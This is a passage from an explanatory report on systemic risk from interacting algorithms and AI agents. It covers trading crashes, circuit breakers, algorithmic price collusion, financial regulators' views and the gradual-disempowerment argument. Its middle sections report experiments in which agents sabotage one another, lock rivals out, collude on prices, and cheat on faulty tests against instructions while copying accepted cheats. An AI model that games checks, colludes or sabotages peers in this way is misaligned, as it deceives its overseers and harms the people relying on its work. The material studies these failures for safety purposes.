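Meanwhile, traders who profit from small price differences between markets had spread the fall to ordinary shares. Many firms' systems shut down automatically when prices moved so strangely, which left even fewer buyers. At one point the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades. Most prices had returned to normal by 3 p.m.

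In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash with those of the three days before. The most active high-frequency traders kept to the same trading pattern as prices fell. They did not support the market, because their programs depended on someone else buying the contracts from them within seconds. A supervisor checking each of these firms for odd behaviour would probably have found none.

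In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the market by placing large orders he meant to cancel, to make sellers seem to outnumber buyers. He pleaded guilty the next year, though researchers still disagree on how much he contributed to the crash. The exchange's pause had taken effect five years before he was charged, and it did not depend on identifying him.

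### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software failed at Knight Capital, a broker that handled a large share of US stock orders, as it was filling 212 customer orders. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that the system sent out four million orders in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. A coding defect had left the system unable to recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.

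Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its computers had sent staff emails that could have helped them catch the error, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts. Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. A rival firm helped rescue Knight and later merged with it.

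The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders beyond preset credit and capital limits, according to Mondaq. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate. A working limit could have contained the damage. If Knight's unwanted holdings grew steadily to, say, $4.5 billion over 45 minutes, they grew by $100 million a minute, and a $200 million cap would have stopped the system in two minutes.

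The SEC's fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so brokers have a strong reason to install such controls even without the threat of a fine. Someone whose agent sends a court forty needless motions has much less reason to do so, because most of the burden falls on the court and the other side.

### Rules that work without knowing intentions

The US rules now form several layers. Some are older than the flash crash, and regulators tightened or added others after it.

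| Control | What it measures | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500's fall since the previous close | A 15-minute halt at 7% and again at 13%, and closure for the day at 20% |
| Price bands | A share's price against its average over the last five minutes | No trading outside the band, which is 5% either way for most large companies, and a five-minute pause if the price stays stuck at the edge |
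| Futures exchange's automatic pause | Whether the waiting orders would move the price too far at once | A pause of a few seconds |
| Pre-trade risk controls | The size, price and number of a broker's orders, and its total exposure | The broker's system blocks the order |

All of these depend on prices, quantities and times that a computer can check instantly. Nobody has to find out whether panic, fraud or a bug caused an order, or whether a person placed it. Mistakes also do little harm. If a share has fallen for a good reason, a pause delays its new price by five minutes, and the bands then move with the average.

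Circuit breakers date from the 1987 stock market crash, but the 2010 flash crash was too small a fall to trigger the version then in force. The present version halted the US market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

Badly designed trading halts can do harm. On 24 August 2015, price bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 US shares and funds. Traders then struggled to value funds whose underlying shares were not trading. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% market move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. Once prices neared the first limit, investors rushed to sell before the second. The regulator suspended the scheme after four days.

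These rules came in quickly by the standards of legislation. The SEC approved the first pauses for individual shares five weeks after the flash crash, and price bands replaced them from April 2013. The regulators took longer, almost five months, to explain the half hour of trading, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that their report contained no specific policy recommendations. In 2012 the SEC ordered a single record of all US share orders, but brokers only began reporting to it in 2020.

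### One model, many traders

Pre-trade controls apply to one broker at a time, so they can miss a danger that arises only from the combined behavior of several firms. If 100 traders each have a 10% chance of selling on a given day and decide independently, ten sell on average, and the number is nearly always between one and twenty. The chance that 50 or more sell on the same day is effectively zero (about 6 × 10⁻²⁴).

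Now suppose that all 100 traders follow the same model, which has a 10% chance each day of advising a sale. The expected number of sellers is still ten, but on average nobody sells on nine days out of ten, and all 100 sell on the other day. A supervisor who inspects the traders one by one would find the same 10% chance of selling in both markets.

Real firms would give a shared model different data and instructions, so their decisions would agree only partly. For *N* traders who each sell with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of sellers, which measures how widely it varies, is

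√( *N* *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] ),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two traders' decisions. With full independence (*ρ* = 0) it is 3, and with one common model (*ρ* = 1) it is 30. A correlation of just 0.1 already raises it to almost 10. If half the traders share a model and the rest decide independently, at least 50 still sell together on about one day in ten. That market is safer than one where everybody shares the model, however, because 50 other traders may be willing to buy.

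### High prices that nobody agreed on

Trading and pricing programs can also harm a market without any sudden movement. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the long-run profit from charging price *a* when the last round's prices were *s*. After each round it updated the entry it had just used:

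new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × (best *Q* available in the next round)],

where *π* is the profit just earned, *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on future profit. The programs tried prices at random at first and gradually settled on those with the highest values. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

With two firms, the programs typically ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over normal competition. With four firms, the share fell to a little over half. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then climbed back to the high price over several rounds. This response made the price cut unprofitable, which is also how human cartels deter their members from cutting prices.

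Critics have objected that such learning is too slow to matter. In one standard setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would take eight years, by which time its market would have changed. But firms can train programs in simulations beforehand, and a trading program that acted once a second would finish 850,000 rounds in under two months of trading. There is also some evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software and found that, where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

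*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates financial markets in which several learning programs have private information about an asset's value. A program that trades heavily on this information moves the price and reveals the information, so all the programs earn more if they all hold back. They learned to do so in two ways. In calm markets, they punished one another much as Calvano's programs had, by trading heavily after a suspicious price movement. In noisy markets, they held back without any punishment. A program that traded heavily and lost money through bad luck rated that strategy poorly and seldom tried it again. Because all the programs learned in the same faulty way, they all traded cautiously and earned more.

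Competition law is hard to apply to both. US law forbids agreements to restrain trade, and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Rivals who merely watch each other and keep their prices high break neither law, partly because a court can hardly order a shop to ignore a competitor's prices. Investigators usually prove a cartel with emails, meetings or a confession, none of which independent learning programs produce. Cases are easier to make when competitors share a supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents to them. The department could cite the landlords' contracts with the company.

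The economist Joseph Harrington (2018) has proposed banning pricing programs with certain properties instead of looking for an agreement. This is more feasible for software than for people because investigators can feed a program a rival's price cut and see whether it retaliates. Such a test could catch the programs Calvano and colleagues describe, but it would miss the overly cautious ones, which do not retaliate. Circuit breakers do not help either, because a price that stays a few per cent too high never leaves its band.

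### What regulators have concluded about AI agents

Conventional trading programs mostly follow strategies that people designed and tested. An AI agent could devise its own, but few firms allow that yet. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the UK's conduct regulator. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered in full use agents to support decisions that people still control, 22% have given some agents conditional autonomy, and 2% have given them broad autonomy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) adds that under a tenth expect agents to execute trades within a year, and that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, among others, do not let AI decide trades by itself. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported.

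The Bank of England has become more concerned as agents have improved. In its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), it warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, still saw no systemic risk from AI in markets that October. By March 2026 the committee expected risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In November it still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but called for safeguards to grow with agents' authority.

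One of the committee's worries is bank runs. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, even though they had to give each instruction themselves. AI agents that watched for bad news and moved their users' savings could make a run faster still, while each did what its user wanted. Some banks have begun to restrict automated access to customers' accounts.

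Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, sets out the Bank's thinking in most detail in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She says that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person cannot realistically approve everything agents do. She raises the possibility of new market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen, which the Bank denied. The Bank is testing whether agents copy one another and deepen sell-offs. In Project Logos, which it runs with partners including the Bank for International Settlements, groups of language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market.

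The International Monetary Fund reached similar conclusions earlier, in its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*. Funds that used AI to pick shares replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more during the turmoil of March 2020. This may be a sign of herding, but the evidence comes from a small group of funds. The IMF advised regulators to review their circuit breakers and the deposits that traders must post against losses.

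The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has concentrated on individual firms. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 practices in June, including testing, human oversight suited to an agent's autonomy, and checks on suppliers. The final report followed in October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The FSB describes the practices as a menu rather than a standard, and a firm that followed all 12 could still sell on the same day as every other firm.

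### Shared suppliers and newly found software flaws

The arithmetic of the 100 traders also applies to technology suppliers. In the UK survey, three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. These figures count relationships and systems, so they do not measure how much of the financial system would stop if one supplier failed.

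Breeden's most immediate concern is AI's growing ability to find security flaws in software. Defenders can use it to find and repair flaws first, but every repair, or patch, also shows attackers where the flaw was. A bank that waits to test a patch leaves itself open to attack, but if every bank installs an untested patch at once, they may all fail together. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. teiss reports that in July the Bank of England could not tell whether better AI would favour attackers or defenders.

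In an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called on financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at many firms (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Breeden suggests letting one bank take over another's basic services during an outage, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do, or requiring key firms to keep completely separate backup systems. Such backups, like circuit breakers, work regardless of what caused the failure.

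### Why the success may not carry over

Even within finance, some existing rules would work better than others with more autonomous traders. Limits on a firm's exposure should still work, because they cap losses however an agent chooses its orders. Trading pauses are less certain to work. The five-second pause in 2010 helped because traders with other views were ready to buy. If most traders used a few similar agents, they might return from a pause with the same orders.

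Other institutions lack much of what made the market rules possible. Most stock orders pass through a limited number of exchanges that follow common rules and can all halt trading at once, whereas political messages travel through many platforms, phone lines and private chats. When a stock's price drops to a penny, people can see within seconds that something has gone wrong. A benefits office has no such signal, because a wrongful refusal looks like a correct one until somebody appeals.

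Courts and elections are also harder to pause than financial markets. Investors lose little when a market closes for 15 minutes, but a court that stopped accepting urgent claims could leave a family without rent money, and the law fixes election dates. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of 6 May 2010 that same day, but an eviction is harder to undo. Financial regulators can also demand detailed trading records, while most of the government offices flooded with AI-written requests could not produce even yearly figures.

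Pre-trade controls are probably the easiest to copy. A court's filing system could automatically reject duplicate documents and citations of nonexistent cases, whether a person or a machine wrote them. A broker's system can also reject an order because too many others have arrived that day, but a court's system could not reject an accurate claim for that reason, since the claimant has a right to a decision.

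Finance might instead help to govern agents elsewhere. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England staff's blog, argues that agents cannot act on a meaningful scale without access to payment systems, so withdrawing that access could serve as a kill switch. It suggests separate rules for agents' finances, which would leave people free to make their own payments. Withdrawing access could stop an agent that rents servers or buys advertising, but would do little about one that files appeals through a free government website for 12p each, using an AI subscription its user has already paid for.

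## Experiments with groups of interacting AI agents

Regulators learned how trading programs affect one another largely from accidents such as the 2010 flash crash. Newer AI agents, built on language models, are easier to study before accidents happen, because a researcher can put a few hundred of them in a shared workspace, change one condition and rerun the experiment.

### Why tests of single models miss group behaviour

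Developers mostly test their models one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways agents that pass such tests can still fail as a group: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on driving conventions from the United States, where drivers move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on conventions from India, where they move to the left. Two copies without this training failed to coordinate in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. The trained pair failed in 31, although each model had learned conventions that work in its own country.

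In a conflict, agents have different goals and reach a result that is worse for some of them than it needed to be, with no gain to the others. Making each agent obey its user does not prevent this, since users want different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model, initially unaware of each other, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but most runs with two older models either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

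Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete, as when the pricing programs described earlier kept prices high.

Copies of one model also tend to act alike, as in the example of the 100 traders, which alone can overload a shared resource. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, with no way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, about 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was only trying to get its own work done, like the applicants who slow down a public office by writing more letters. A cap on requests per agent would probably have prevented most of the overload.

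### How cheating spread among programming agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis of each experiment. Every agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its automatic tests, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited cheating on the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could break the rule and pass.

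Agents in a team could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| What the agent knew or saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only a statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
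| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Testing this model without other agents would have been badly misleading. The 7% cheating rate would lead a developer to expect about one cheat in a team of 16. But once the record contains one accepted cheat, the rate is 94%, so about 14 of the other 15 agents would cheat too.

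In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated even though they had no earlier example of cheating to follow. Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance in their instructions. Agents seem to have treated a description of how the check worked as permission to satisfy it by any means.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it, probably because other agents could still learn the method from a rejected cheat. The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw one also cheated. If six agents read each cheat and 34% of them copy it, each cheat leads to about two more, so cheating could keep growing even with a reviewer that rejects almost every cheat. Real growth would be slower, because the same agents often read several cheats. Removing rejected cheats from the record might stop the spread, but Vaid has not tested this.

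Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

Cheating carried over to new tasks mainly within a single conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank, with rates of 39% and 32%.

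Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always worked honestly. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%.

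Copying does not explain all of the cheating. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents free to choose, yet 11% cheated in the first round after it did. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail also leads agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The spread also depends heavily on the task, since no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions on the networks' other problem.

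The study is also narrower than its 20,111 agents and six leading commercial models suggest. It counts each agent again in every round, so there were closer to 12,000 separate agents, and 80% of the 20,111 ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. All five OpenAI models copied cheats that had been accepted. The sixth model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one, so contagion is avoidable, at least on this task. But in a different setting, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

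### A market and a fishery

Groups of agents can also serve people well. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained on their behalf without consulting them. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. They rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

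Anthropic also ran trial versions of the market that randomly assigned employees a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The employees didn't notice, and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. This is a problem for any institution that relies on complaints, such as a small-claims court or a consumer regulator, because people who don't know they lost out have no reason to complain. The market was also friendly, since the traders were colleagues who would see one another again and no company was trying to exploit them.

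Agents have a poorer record with shared resources. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents fish the same lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round. The fish left in the lake doubled before the next round, up to a capacity *C*, so the group could take *C*/2 from a full lake each round indefinitely. With *C* = 100, the lake could supply 50 units a round, well above the 35 the agents needed.

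In half of the main games, the agents could also write laws as short programs and pass them by majority vote. When the lake was plentiful, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 30 of 40 games with laws and 21 of 40 without. That is promising, but the difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons Rehm made. When the lake's capacity fell over time to 56, so that it could supply only 28 units, laws hardly helped. One game in 40 succeeded with laws, and none did without them.

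A smaller group could have lived on 28 units, but the agents nearly always voted down laws to expel a member, even though they often proposed them. In a controlled test, approval of an expulsion law was 8% when the ballot named the agent to be expelled immediately, and 55% when the law postponed the expulsion until a later crisis. Whoever designs the ballot would have great influence over such a group.

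### What carries over to courts and agencies

Experiments like these are good for identifying causes. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, so the label must explain the difference in copying. The experiments can't establish how often such copying happens in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and gave honest agents no way to pass. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that unwanted behaviour also seems to have spread between agents in real incidents, but that it is not yet clear how strong the effect is.

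A public office could create a similar problem by accident. Suppose an online benefits form wrongly rejects everyone who truthfully reports two part-time jobs. An agent filing for one of these people could get the claim accepted by reporting only one job. If agents shared notes on which claims the office had accepted, the false answer could spread to thousands of claims before anyone noticed. The best remedy would be to fix the form. Until then, telling agents about the fault might help, but how much would depend on the model. In Vaid's experiments, a note saying the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% for the older GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

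Vaid's agents had nothing to lose by cheating. A claimant can go to prison for fraud, and a lawyer who misleads a court can lose her licence, so both have reason to supervise their agents. Anthropic points out that agents themselves enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. None of these experiments included a threat of punishment for the person using an agent, so it is unknown how much that threat would affect the agent's behaviour.

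The agents were also unusually alike. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. That should make some failures rarer. But if most claimants used one of three or four popular assistants, a court could still receive thousands of filings from nearly identical agents.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) goes beyond experiments and imagines whole systems run by agents. In the first scenario, agents trade electricity in a smart grid, a power network that software helps to balance. They make prices swing by following one another, or jointly keep prices high. In the second, interacting agents in welfare administration end up implicitly scoring citizens. These projections give regulators a list of failures to look for, but no evidence that any of them will happen.

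### How to stress-test an institution

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose using AI agents to simulate how institutions would cope with large-scale AI participation before it happens. They want to know how many submissions a comment system can take before useful information gets lost, how the range of opinions changes when most people use the same model, and how much harder a false belief is to correct the longer an assistant has reinforced it.

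To answer the first question, the tester has to know the right answer beforehand. In the street-closure example, the tester could give each simulated resident a known stake in the outcome, let AI write a growing share of the letters, and see at what point officials no longer recognise who has most to lose. The range of opinions needs a measure too. One option is the effective number of arguments,

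*D* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *pₙ*²),

where *p*₁ is the share of letters that mainly make the first argument, and so on. If ten arguments are equally common, *D* is 10. If one of them fills 70% of the letters and the other nine share the rest equally, *D* falls to 2, even though all ten still appear.

The number of claims processed would be a poor measure of a benefits office's performance, because staff can keep up by deciding carelessly. A test would have to include claims with known correct outcomes and count the wrong refusals and wrong payments. It should also measure who gives up, how long people wait and how long the office takes to recover. An office that can handle 1,000 claims a week and normally receives 950 would build up a backlog of 2,000 during a four-week surge of 1,500 a week. Once demand returned to normal, it could clear only 50 of the backlogged claims a week, so it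 would need another 40 weeks to catch up.

Using AI agents in place of people is the least reliable part of the proposal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that such simulations inherit the models' biases and need checking against real data. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve openly available models in classic economic games. In one, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. Eight of eleven models made first payments close to people's, but none matched what people paid by the end. In a different game, swapping the order of two options changed one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

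Many models also responded badly to incentives. In a bargaining game, players who refused an offer got 40 points, so they should have refused anything lower, but only one of the twelve models set its minimum at 40. An agency could not use a simulation built on the other eleven to predict how claimants would react to a €30 fee. Bin Tareaf ran all the models on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may do better.

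This matters less when the simulated agents stand for real agents. A tester studying how filing agents would strain an office can use the same models that claimants use and have the office's own staff handle the cases. The simulation should first reproduce the flooding that Schmitz and colleagues found, in which people submit AI-written text by hand. Until it does, its results for agents that file on their own would not deserve much trust. It should also cover the institutions under most pressure. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention comment systems, regulatory procedures and public deliberation, but 73% of the flooding cases concern public and judicial services.

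An agency could probably run such a test on a copy of its own system without new legislation. It would have to repeat the test as claimants change assistants, because a result for one model may not hold for the next. In Vaid's experiments, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with Claude Opus 5.5 cut the share of agents that copied an accepted cheat from nearly all to none.

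## The argument that institutions stay accountable only while they need people

A stress test can show whether a benefits office would cope with claims from AI agents, but not whether a government would still run a good benefits office once AI did most of the work that people do now. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people largely because they depend on them, and that AI could end this dependence. They use the title phrase to mean a slow, possibly permanent loss of human influence, which could happen without AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. Like the accumulative risk described earlier, it would build up from many small changes.

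### The steps of the argument

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence them in two ways. They steer deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to treat them tolerably because they need their labour, taxes, military service and consent.
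3. As AI takes over labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area weaken correction in the others. For example, a company can spend its AI profits on lobbying for weaker rules, which then raise its profits.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may even struggle to secure food and land.

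The argument holds that competition keeps anyone from stopping the replacement of people by AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and a country that holds back falls behind its rivals. Employers also pay social contributions and minimum wages for people but not for software. Once firms and students expect a job to disappear, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes replacement even more attractive.

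How quickly competition shifts a market toward AI-run firms depends on how much faster those firms grow. Suppose firms that let AI decide start with 10% of a market, while rivals that keep people in charge grow by 3% a year. The AI-run firms would need 46 years to reach half the market if they grew by 8% a year, but less than nine if they grew by 33%.

People might not feel poorer as they lose influence. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable.

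The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear along with their community, but ideas that AI systems pass to one another would not face that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, and these became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and it was spread mostly by people rather than by AI systems.

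### Why a selfish government builds schools

Taxes show most clearly how dependence can help people. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools, which raises the pupils' later output by $5 billion. At a tax rate of 30%, it gets $1.5 billion back, so even a ruler who cared nothing for children would build the schools. In general, they pay for themselves if

*t* × *g* > *c*,

where *t* is the tax rate, *g* is the extra output and *c* is the cost. If AI did so much of the work that the same schools added only $2 billion, the government would get back $0.6 billion and lose money. The break-even point is $3.3 billion, so the selfish reason for building schools would disappear while education was still very productive.

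Kulveit and colleagues describe several such ties between institutions and people.

| What people supply | How it restrains those in power | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Workers can strike, or refuse to join a harmful industry | Employers could use AI workers instead |
| Taxes | The government gains when its citizens prosper | Revenue could come from AI profits |
| Spending | Companies make what people want to buy | People without wages would buy less |
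| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, and have families among the population | Surveillance and autonomous weapons would need fewer of them |
| Officials' judgement | A clerk or judge can interpret a harsh rule humanely | An automated system might apply it without discretion |

Democracies also spend heavily on people who will never repay the cost. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments compete for their votes. This is good evidence that voting rights can work for people who aren't economically useful, at least for part of the population. But retired people's votes count because judges, officials and police officers respect election results, and gradual disempowerment would affect those roles too.

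Being needed also doesn't guarantee people power. Slave owners depended on people who had no rights. Workers gain leverage when they can withhold something that is hard to replace, which usually requires some freedom to organise. A state that needs its people may also try to shape how they behave. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Agustina Paglayan (2022) to support the link between dependence and public education, but Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

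### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Its rulers have less reason to bargain with taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and wealthy families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to behave similarly.

Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined the same data and found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of their oil industries. If they are right, oil harms democracy mainly when the government receives the money directly.

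Norway found oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and remained one. Today's democracies might likewise keep their elections and courts if AI profits replaced wages. But Norway still pays for most public spending with ordinary taxes and needs its people to work, so its history doesn't show what happens when a government can do without them.

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they cannot vote and have little bargaining power. Citizens, whose labour matters less to the economy, receive generous benefits. This counts against any simple rule that institutions look after whoever they need most. Still, the citizens' position resembles relative disempowerment, because they live well but have little control over their government.

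AI could be worse for accountability than oil in one respect, because it could replace some of the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Even the richest oil state still needs these people. On the other hand, AI profits go first to companies, so a government has to tax them before it can spend the money. The companies might then gain the leverage that taxpayers lost, especially if they could move their business abroad. Unlike oil states, countries without large AI companies could lose wages and income tax without getting any AI revenue in return.

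### Harm without full automation

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that grows as AI replaces people, but Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI already damages institutions when people use it as intended. They call current AI systems "a death sentence" for institutions such as the law, universities and the press.

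Hartzog and Silbey mean something less tangible by an institution than a court building or its staff. For them it consists of shared norms and values, which people learn by working together and gradually adapt. They argue that AI damages these in three ways:

- It erodes expertise. If the AI is right, staff lose practice and stop passing on what they know. If it is wrong, they spend their time repairing its mistakes.
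- It cuts decisions short. Automation removes moments when a colleague might object or a manager might reconsider, and it hands some moral choices to the developer.
- It isolates people. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague misses the contact through which people learn to disagree and trust one another.

There is some evidence for the loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without the AI, they found such growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. It does not show that patients were worse off overall, since doctors may have found more growths when they used the AI. But it suggests that a hospital can become less able to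 work without AI within months, even if it has not replaced any staff.

Hartzog and Silbey's argument is weaker where it treats AI's present limits as permanent. They write in their draft that AI "can only look backwards" because it depends on existing knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with AI now leading a growing share of research at AI companies. They also infer a great deal about institutions from how the technology works. Even if AI makes it tempting to skip a discussion, most courts or newspapers may not do so, and institutions can make rules against it.

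Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. According to its abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he questions what they compare AI with, which seems to be institutions as they ought to work, with careful deliberation and a shared purpose. Real courts and universities often fall well short. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between flawed help from AI and no help at all. Perlman wants people to judge each use of AI by its costs and benefits in an actual institution.

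Perlman is right that a fair judgement needs a realistic baseline, and Hartzog and Silbey's account tends to overlook people such as the self-represented litigants described earlier. But AI can benefit each user and still damage the institution. If AI drafts every routine contract, clients save money, while young lawyers lose the work they used to learn from. The full damage appears years later, when a firm needs senior lawyers who can tell that a draft is wrong.

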